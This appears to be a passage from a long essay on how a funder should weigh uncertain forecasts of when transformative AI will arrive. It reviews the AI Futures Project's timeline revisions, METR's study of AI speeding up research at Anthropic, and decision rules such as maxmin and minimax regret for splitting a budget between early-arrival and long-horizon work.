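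The table gives the time needed to get from 15 minutes to each forecaster's threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. It leaves out the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| How the time horizon grows | 1.5-month tasks | 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 70 months | 114 months |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 5% shorter | 36 months | 51 months |
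| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the predicted arrival by more than three and a half years on the slowest curve and by about eight months on the fastest. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less to a forecaster who uses the fastest curve.

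The data available in 2025 were not enough to determine which curve was right. titotal argued that the recent speed-up might be a permanent shift to a faster exponential, or a one-off gain from training AI systems to work as agents. Many other curves grow faster than an exponential, including the one in the table where each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, which takes 90 months to reach infinity. The original model set this reduction at 10% in every simulation, with no allowance for uncertainty.

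Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about method but accepted some of the objections. One of the project's arguments for the fast curve was that AI companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this was, if anything, evidence of slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. A later version of the model also let the 10% vary.

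By August 2026 the forecasters had conceded more, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve could lead to vastly different predictions.

Even a well-built model can fail because one input is wrong. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's verdict that an older model by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra was close on company spending and the price of computing. But it assumed, largely based on one paper, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

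### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions more openly than most forecasters, so readers can see what moved them. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing its scenario. By April 2025, his median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept 2027 because changing the year would have taken a lot of work, Lifland explained in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

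| Published | Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Start an intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automate coding | Median late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automate coding | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automate coding | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automate coding | Median mid-2030 |
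| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Replace the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six authors | Replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |

The thresholds rise down the table, so the rows are not all comparable. The new model of December 2025 moved the group's dates several years later. In the spring of 2026, both forecasters then moved their medians for coding alone about 18 months earlier.

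Part of the spring revision came from data. Newly tested models stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the whole revision.

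In August the group added two ways of forecasting automated coding, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20. The excess then has to double about 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts automated coding at around May 2028.

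Kokotajlo thought current uplift could be as low as about 1.04, the bottom of the range METR found in a study it thought was biased downwards. The excess over 1 would then have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would put the date in the spring of 2030. Anthropic employees' own reports implied a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which gives late 2027 if current uplift is 2.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the same people chose the inputs for every method and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

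### What changed in November 2026

The largest revision followed a study of Anthropic by METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though figures near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

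The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

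Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and counting 80% of that increase gives about the same number. The same calculation gives 1.3 with the all-developer figure of 1.4, and less than 1.1 with the lowest figure of 1.1. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

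The group then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
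| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All six authors concluded that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. Yet their estimates of the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, even though they shared a model, a threshold and an alarming piece of news.

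The authors published quickly because the matter seemed urgent. They acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, though probably not enough to overturn the main conclusions, and that staff might overstate how much AI helps them. The group had some possible explanations for why its earlier model had gone wrong, but called that analysis highly preliminary.

The table is also less reassuring than it looks. Most of its rows use information from the same company, so if Anthropic's figures are misleading, several dates will be wrong together. Keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up also relies on the extreme tail of a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong. When the group also required those runs to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

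Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working if METR is right. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so to double the overall pace they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which makes progress proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. With the same computing power, improving algorithms two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guessed that the current multiple of labour was about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace.

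Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, which is close. But Cotra called the estimate very uncertain, and using the square assumes that labour counts for half of the process. If it counted for a third, the power would be three and the range would be 8 to 27.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already expected something like METR's conclusion, and pointed to an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier that estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz acknowledged that publicly released models alone could support a case for one sudden jump with no lasting change in the rate. The evidence of a faster trend came from models that Anthropic had not released.

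In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If experts all relied on METR's study, their agreement would add little independent evidence.

The December 2025 revision looks worse in this light, because it came largely from assuming a smaller speed-up of AI research before coding was automated. An earlier model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had also added time to allow for unknown mistakes and preferred 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate, but three months later he expected something more capable than a superhuman coder to arrive in 2027.

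### Two wordings of one question

The dates AI researchers give in surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

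An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the gap was not due to one unusual sample.

Unlike the AI Futures Project's changes of mind, the gap between these two dates cannot be a response to events, because nothing happened between one wording and the other. It suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion about the date and formed one from the question. The word "occupation" may have brought to mind jobs that seem hard to automate. Averaging the two dates would not fix the problem. A funder can reasonably give such answers very little weight, except as evidence that being an AI researcher does not make someone a good forecaster of AI.

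### How the forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, made in 2022 by 169 people who were either superforecasters or experts in those fields. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

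Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

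Benjamin Todd included the forecasts he made on an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of difficult mathematics and programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
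| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were above average but still far too low. Predictions about mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

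Forecasts in an earlier survey were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, many of them fairly junior AI professionals who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2040. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exact on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and on a test of machine-learning research (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). They were too low on cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

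These numbers are evidence that AI forecasts have some value. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was 2% at the start and 24% after the release of a stronger model, and the forecasters still predicted the result a year later to within a percentage point.

Accuracy on the 2025 questions is little help in deciding whose arrival dates to believe. Respondents who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on those questions as respondents who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how long AI will take to surpass humans after it passes the tests.

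Some forecasters have expected AI to advance faster than it did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks famous predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four were wrong because AI had advanced more slowly than predicted. One of the four was Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

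AI systems may soon offer an inexpensive second opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best ones are now about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. But superforecasters were the group that most underestimated AI, so this result is only partly reassuring for a funder worried about AI dates.

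### Should a funder correct for slow forecasts?

If most forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress, a funder should move its probability range up, not merely widen it. Suppose the funder starts at p = 0.3 and widens that to a range of 0.15 to 0.45. Half of the added width covers the possibility that forecasters have been expecting AI too soon. A range of perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 would better reflect the direction of their errors. With a tipping point of one third, that shift could easily change the budget.

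The evidence for a lean is weaker than the number of errors suggests. If five forecasts were unbiased and independent, the chance of all five missing on the same side would be one in sixteen. But the forecasts Todd scored were about the same technology over the same period. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too slow was that nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued, so his misses are closer to one repeated mistake than to five separate ones.

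Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd says he had fixed this one by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. The AI Futures Project has already moved its dates because of the METR study, so a funder who moves them again for that reason counts the same evidence twice. A correction makes most sense for forecasts from before 2026 that nobody has updated, and for forecasts by superforecasters, who were furthest off.

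The AI Futures Project's record shows the risk of correcting a forecast for its latest error. In February 2026 the group's grading showed that AI was progressing more slowly than in its scenario, which would have justified later dates. By November the group thought that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. A funder who had adopted later dates because of the February grading would have moved them in the wrong direction.

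Even when a correction is in the right direction, its size is hard to choose. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and by September 2026 it had scored 94%. Someone could conclude that AI will arrive about three years earlier than forecasters expect, or in about a fifth of the time they expect. The first rule would move Toby Ord's March 2026 median from 2038 to 2035, and the second would move it to 2028. A pandemic programme that needs eight years to produce results would finish in time only under the first rule.

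Most of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress were about test scores and revenue, not wider effects. People in Epoch AI's survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. If transformative AI means AI that has changed the world, and not just AI that passes every test, a correction based on test-score forecasts may be too large.

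Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions, where extending a straight line on a graph works well. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was mostly right about chatbots, agents and the cost of training, but mostly wrong about propaganda, censorship and the internet splitting into ideological camps. *AI 2027* has a similar pattern, since China has not centralised its AI companies as the scenario predicted. Nardo thinks AI development will increasingly depend on politics, economics and culture, which don't follow straight lines.

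This matters because the AI Futures Project's latest dates assume that no one slows AI down. A funder needs the probability that AI actually arrives, which is

p = P(early | no slowdown) × (1 − s) + P(early | slowdown) × s,

where s is the chance of a substantial slowdown. Suppose a funder who takes the November update seriously puts the chance that AI arrives before an eight-year programme produces results at 0.9 without a slowdown and 0.2 with one. Then p = 0.9 − 0.7s, which stays above one third unless s is more than about 0.81. The funder hardly needs to forecast politics to prefer early-arrival work. For a two-year programme the figures might be 0.5 and 0.1, so that p = 0.5 − 0.4s, and the preference reverses once s passes about 0.42. For that programme, the funder's choice depends on a political forecast of the kind that AI forecasters have mostly got wrong.

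## When distrust of the probabilities leads to a split

After the revisions of 2026, a funder could reasonably refuse to choose a single number for p, the probability that AI comes early. If it keeps the range of 0.15 to 0.6, some decision rules lead it to divide the 100-unit budget and others do not. Among the rules that lead to a split, the shares differ.

Let x be the share that goes to early-arrival work, now written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A unit of money then has an expected value of x(1 + 3p) + (1 − x)(3 − 3p). For any given x this is a straight line in p, so its lowest and highest values are always at the ends of the range:

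- at p = 0.15 it is 2.55 − 1.1x
- at p = 0.6 it is 1.2 + 1.6x

Moving money to early-arrival work lowers the first figure and raises the second.

### What each rule does with the range

Maximising expected value requires a single probability. At the midpoint of the range, 0.375, a unit of money has an expected value of 1.875 + 0.25x, which is highest at x = 1. The advantage is slight, but because returns are constant, it is enough to justify moving the whole budget.

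Under maxmin expected utility, the funder chooses the plan with the highest worst case, which here is an even split. The worst case is 1.2 + 1.6x when x is below 0.5, which rises with x, and 2.55 − 1.1x when x is above 0.5, which falls as x grows. It is therefore highest at x = 0.5, where the plan does 2 units of good per unit of money whether AI comes early or late.

The weighted rule, which gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case the rest, gives the same answer as maxmin if the funder is pessimistic enough. With α = 0.75, the score is about 1.54 + 0.93x up to the even split and 2.21 − 0.43x beyond it, so x = 0.5 is again best. But if α is below about 0.59, the best plan is to put everything into early-arrival work, because its best case of 2.8 gets more weight.

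Under the smooth rule, the answer depends on how much the funder dislikes ambiguity. Suppose it puts half the weight on each end of the range and takes the logarithm of each expected value. The best x then satisfies

1.6 / (1.2 + 1.6x) = 1.1 / (2.55 − 1.1x),

which gives x ≈ 0.78. A square root bends less than a logarithm, and the same calculation with a square root gives x ≈ 1.07. That is more than the whole budget, so the funder stops at x = 1. A mild dislike of ambiguity therefore produces no split at all.

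Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for the same p. If p is above one third, the best plan is x = 1, and a funder who chose x loses (6p − 2)(1 − x) per unit of money. This is largest at p = 0.6, where it is 1.6(1 − x). If p is below one third, the best plan is x = 0 and the loss is (2 − 6p)x, which is largest at p = 0.15, where it is 1.1x. Raising x shrinks the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

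1.6(1 − x) = 1.1x, so x = 1.6 / 2.7 ≈ 0.59.

On a budget of 100 units, the largest possible regret is then about 65 units of good, compared with 80 for the even split, 110 for putting everything into early-arrival work and 160 for putting everything into long-horizon work.

E-admissibility, the permissive rule, still allows every value of x.

### Changing the range or the payoffs

If the funder's range is instead 0.3 to 0.8, the largest regrets become 2.8(1 − x) and 0.2x, and minimax regret raises the early-arrival share to about 0.93. If the funder puts no limits on p, the largest regrets are 4(1 − x) and 2x, and the minimax-regret share is two thirds. The maxmin share is 0.5 in both cases, and for every other range that extends to both sides of one third. If the bottom of the range rises above one third, the maxmin share jumps to 1.

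Whether the budget is split also depends on the payoffs. If long-horizon work does 9 units of good instead of 3 when AI comes late, the tipping point rises to p = 2/3. That is above the entire original range, so every rule gives long-horizon work the whole budget, as with the outstanding pandemic project.

A smaller improvement makes maxmin behave oddly. If long-horizon work does 5 units of good when AI comes late, the tipping point is p = 0.5, still inside the range. Minimax regret cuts the early-arrival share from 0.59 to 0.22, as one would expect. Maxmin raises it from 0.5 to 0.625, so long-horizon work loses money because it has become better. The late scenario now needs less money to reach a given outcome, so maxmin moves money to protect the early one. This matters to a funder who likes the even split in the original example, because the same rule produced it.

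### Diminishing returns

All these results assume constant returns. Suppose instead that the good done by each kind of work grows with the square root of the money spent on it. Write A for 1 + 3p and B for 3 − 3p. Apart from a constant that depends on the size of the budget, the funder now maximises A√x + B√(1 − x). At the best split, a little more money would do equal good in either use:

A / √x = B / √(1 − x), so x = A² / (A² + B²).

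This gives x = 0.24 at p = 0.15, x = 0.56 at p = 0.375 and x = 0.84 at p = 0.6, so maximizing expected value is now enough to split the budget. The split is also much less sensitive to p. Raising p from 0.33 to 0.34 moves about 1.5 units of money, whereas with constant returns it moved all 100.

The table shows how many of the 100 units each rule assigns to early-arrival work. The last two columns use the original range, and the last column uses the original payoffs with square-root returns.

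| Rule | p from 0.15 to 0.6 | p from 0.3 to 0.8 | No limits on p | Long-horizon work pays 9 | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Maxmin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Weighted best and worst case (α = 0.75) | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Smooth (logarithm, half the weight on each end) | 78 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 56 |
| Minimax regret | 59 | 93 | 67 | 0 | 56 |
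| E-admissibility | any | any | any | 0 | 24 to 84 |
| Fixed half-and-half share | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Distrust of the probabilities can therefore justify dividing a budget even when returns are constant. But the shares come from the calculation, so they change when the payoffs or the range change. Only the last row stays the same, because it doesn't depend on anything in the example.

The last column may matter most in practice. With square-root returns, every rule that gives a definite answer puts between 50 and 56 units into early-arrival work, so the choice of rule hardly matters, although it determined the split under constant returns. A funder whose grants have steeply diminishing returns would probably learn more by measuring how fast they diminish than by settling the philosophical question of how to decide under ambiguity. The payoffs still matter, though. If long-horizon work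 has a payoff of 9, the square-root formula at the midpoint leaves only about 12 units for early-arrival work.

### Manski's divided treatments

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, works through the same problem with people in place of money. A planner who wants to maximize average welfare must assign each member of a population to treatment A or treatment B, and the members look identical to the planner. If the planner knew which treatment was better on average, the planner should give it to everyone. But the evidence often shows only that the two averages lie in a set of possible values, with A better for some of those values and B better for others.

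Let M(A) be the largest amount by which A might beat B, and M(B) the largest amount by which B might beat A. The minimax-regret share for treatment B is

M(B) / (M(A) + M(B)).

For the funder, early-arrival work can beat long-horizon work by up to 1.6 and lose to it by up to 1.1, which again gives early-arrival work a share of 1.6 / 2.7. Manski explains the split as a balance between two errors. Giving everyone treatment A avoids all harm if A is better but does the most harm if B is better. Dividing the population is certain to put some people on the wrong treatment, but it avoids putting everyone on it.

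The proof is in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski 2005). As the share on B rises from 0 to 1, the largest regret in the cases where A is better rises steadily from zero, while the largest regret in the cases where B is better falls steadily to zero. The two curves cross exactly once, strictly between 0 and 1, and the crossing is the minimax-regret choice. This requires two treatments, each better than the other in at least one possible case, and regret that changes continuously with the share. It doesn't matter why the planner is ignorant, or whether welfare rises in proportion to the average outcome. If the funder valued the logarithm of the good it did, for instance, its minimax-regret share would be 0.57 instead of 0.59.

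The result can fail when there are three options. Manski adds a third treatment that does exactly as well, in every possible case, as the best mixture of the first two, so giving it to everyone is as good as dividing people between the first two. For the funder, the third option would be a single programme that did about 2.4 units of good per unit of money if AI came early and 1.8 if it came late. General emergency planning might be roughly like this. Putting the whole budget into such a programme would protect the funder against error as well as a 59/41 split does.

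Manski's best-known illustration is an imaginary disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who does not get the right treatment. Only one of the two available treatments works, and it works on everybody. In the 2005 version, experts agree that treatment b has a 70% chance of being the right one. Giving b to everyone maximises the expected number of survivors but carries a 30% chance of human extinction. A planner who maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate would give b to 70% of people and the other treatment to 30%, because the logarithm makes extinction infinitely bad.

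A later version of the case, in Manski's *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), has no probabilities. Giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half survive. Although the case is built to make division attractive, Manski thinks one can reasonably argue either for dividing or for giving everyone the same treatment and hoping it works.

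### Two ways to measure regret

The x-pox example also shows that "regret" can mean two things. If the planner measures regret against knowing which treatment works, minimax regret assigns half the population to each treatment, and the 70% doesn't affect the split. The funder in the 100-unit example instead measured regret against knowing the right p, which would still leave it unsure when AI would come.

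Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, use the first kind of regret with a set of probabilities. They average it under each admitted probability distribution and then minimise the highest average. For the funder, choosing x costs 4(1 − x) if AI comes early and 2x if it comes late, so the average regret is

4p(1 − x) + 2(1 − p)x.

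The maximum of this kind of regret over the range is smallest at x = 2/3. The same is true for every range that extends to both sides of one third, including 0.3 to 0.8, where the other kind of regret gave 0.93. A funder that wants to minimise its maximum regret therefore also has to choose which kind of regret to use before it can set its budget.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also find that a plan chosen before the data arrive generally differs from the one the same planner would choose afterwards. The funder would have to decide in advance whether to stick to its plan, a problem that also came up with maxmin and free evidence.

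Planners who give large regrets more than proportional weight, for example by squaring them, can end up splitting the budget even without ambiguity. If the funder is sure of p and minimises average squared regret, it minimises 16p(1 − x)² + 4(1 − p)x², which gives x = 4p / (1 + 3p), or 0.71 at p = 0.375. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) summarises earlier results for cases where data could in principle reveal the better treatment. In these cases, minimax rules based on average regret choose one treatment, while those based on average squared regret divide people between the two. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) applies squared regret to people who respond differently to a treatment. The division again depends on the payoffs, and it comes closer to half and half as the squared gains and squared losses become more equal.

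### When maxmin stops splitting or ignores the evidence

Maxmin gives an even split in the example only because a single unknown, p, makes one kind of work better exactly when it makes the other worse, so they can't both turn out badly. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) considers two treatments whose average effects are each known only within bounds and could both be at their lower bounds together. Maximin, which is maxmin without the probabilities, then gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound, while minimax regret still divides people between the two.

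In the funder's range, early-arrival work is worth between 1.45 and 2.8 per unit of money, and long-horizon work between 1.2 and 2.55. If both could be at their lowest at once, the worst case for any mixture would be 1.45x + 1.2(1 − x), where x is the early-arrival share, and maxmin would put everything into early-arrival work. Allowing both to be low at once is probably more realistic, since a pandemic programme could fail because of bad management while AI safety research fails because the researchers chose the wrong problem. The minimax-regret share would stay at 0.59, because the largest gap in each direction would not change.

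Maximin can also make evidence useless. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study a policymaker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo. In their main example, the only evidence is estimates of how the policy worked in other countries. They prove that, under a fairly mild condition, keeping the status quo whatever the estimates are is an optimal maximin rule. The condition is that the status quo's worst outcome overall is no worse than its worst outcome in situations where the new policy would not help. Under this rule, even excellent results from every other country would make no difference, because the policy might still fail at home.

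In the 100-unit example, the maxmin split does change once the whole probability range is on one side of one third. But a funder who raised its range from 0.15–0.6 to 0.3–0.8, perhaps after months of studying forecasts, would still split its money evenly. People who want a fixed share may see this as an advantage, but it is hard to see why a funder would pay for the research.

Montiel Olea and colleagues show that minimax regret doesn't always give a unique answer. When the evidence leaves enough doubt about which policy is better, infinitely many rules tie for the smallest maximum regret, and different rules can recommend different divisions from the same data. They suggest choosing the rule that least often divides people between the policies. A funder who wanted a unique answer would need an extra principle like this one, and their rule is chosen to avoid splitting where possible.

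### More than two causes

Coefficient Giving's worldview diversification raises the same issue with several causes at once. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to give it a statistical foundation, assuming constant returns so that diminishing returns could not be the reason for splitting. The value of a unit of money in each cause is uncertain but has an upper and a lower bound. A funder who minimises its worst possible loss relative to choosing the best cause then divides the money. The writer calls this rule minimax, but it is minimax regret. If there are two causes and both lower bounds are zero, each cause gets money in proportion to its upper bound. A cause that could do up to 8 units of good per unit of money would get twice as much as one that could do up to 4.

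The upper bounds are the weak point, as the writer admits. They set the budget, but hardly anyone can say how much good a cause could do at most. If one cause's upper bound doubled from 4 to 8 while the other's stayed at 4, the first cause's share would rise from a half to two thirds. A funder that turned to minimax regret because it could not estimate p would have to estimate these bounds instead, which is arguably harder.

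The writer then ran a simulation that drew the values of two causes from skewed distributions. It found the division that a risk-averse funder, who valued the logarithm of the total good done, would prefer. The writer tested how closely three simpler methods matched that division. The first put everything into the cause with the higher average value, the second divided the money in proportion to a high estimate for each cause (the 95th percentile), and the third divided it in proportion to the averages.

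Going all in came closest most often, but its misses were large, and dividing by the averages had the smallest average squared error. But with much weaker risk aversion, going all in had the smaller error, and using the 80th percentile instead of the 95th made the second method better than both others.

This is modest support for proportional shares. The simulation measured how close each method came to the division a risk-averse funder wanted, not how much good each method did, and such a funder usually wants to divide its money. Its shares also depended on the estimated value of each cause, so a funder using them would move money when the estimates changed.

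A stronger case for equal shares comes from finance. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, show that dividing money equally among N investments is rational for an investor who is sufficiently unsure about the probabilities of losses. The forum post *Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity* applies this to donations. If a donor is very unsure of every option, and about equally so, an equal division comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. The post adds that doing nothing is also an uncertain option and deserves at most an equal share, so being clueless doesn't justify keeping all the money.

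Of these results, this one comes closest to a fixed share. But it requires high and similar uncertainty about every option, and a funder can easily know more about one option than another. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate the returns of individual assets accurately. The size of an equal share also depends on how the funder lists the options. With one option for early-arrival work and one for long-horizon work, each gets half. If the funder splits long-horizon work into pandemics and nuclear war, early-arrival work drops to a third, though nothing about AI has changed.

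### Is it right to be cautious about doing good?

A commenter on the worldview-diversification post accepted the mathematics but questioned the risk aversion behind the simulation. People can reasonably be risk-averse about their own consumption, since a tenth apple is worth less to them than the first, but it is less clear why the tenth person helped should matter less than the first. Suppose a donor must choose between a 60% chance of helping two people, with a 40% chance of helping nobody, and helping one of them for certain, chosen by a fair coin. A sufficiently risk-averse donor would choose the second option. But each person has a 60% chance of being helped under the first option and only 50% under the second, so both would want the donor to take the risk.

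The writer replied that they were risk-averse themselves and had not tried to persuade anyone else to be. They added that risk neutrality also has strange results, such as the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with an infinite expected value seems to be worth any price. The commenter pointed out that risk aversion alone doesn't avoid the paradox, because larger prizes bring it back. Judging by this exchange, a funder who wants to rely on risk aversion still owes its beneficiaries a moral argument for doing so.

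Risk aversion about one's own impact is even harder to defend. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can lead to preferences that violate stochastic dominance. A person with such preferences may choose one option when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall good, and a better chance of reaching some. If many people act this way, the result can be worse by everyone's own standards. A funder that favors the even split because it guarantees 200 units of good should ask whether it cares about the total amount of good or about its own contribution.

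These objections are weaker against minimax regret and maxmin when the funder uses them only because it has no single p. Such a funder may be willing to take a known 60% chance of helping two people, but here nobody, including the beneficiaries, can say whether the chance is 60% or 15%. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* treats aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity as separate attitudes, and notes that some philosophers defend both against the usual view that one should maximise expected utility. Still, the funder needs a reason to guard against the least favourable p when it could use an average instead.

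### Revising the shares as evidence arrives

Manski does not treat a minimax-regret share as permanent. In his 2009 paper, a school district considers adding a summer programme to its middle-school curriculum. Students under the existing curriculum complete an average of 2.7 years of high school in the four years after middle school. Nobody has tried the new programme, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 4 years. The minimax-regret share of students to enrol is (4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0), or 32.5%.

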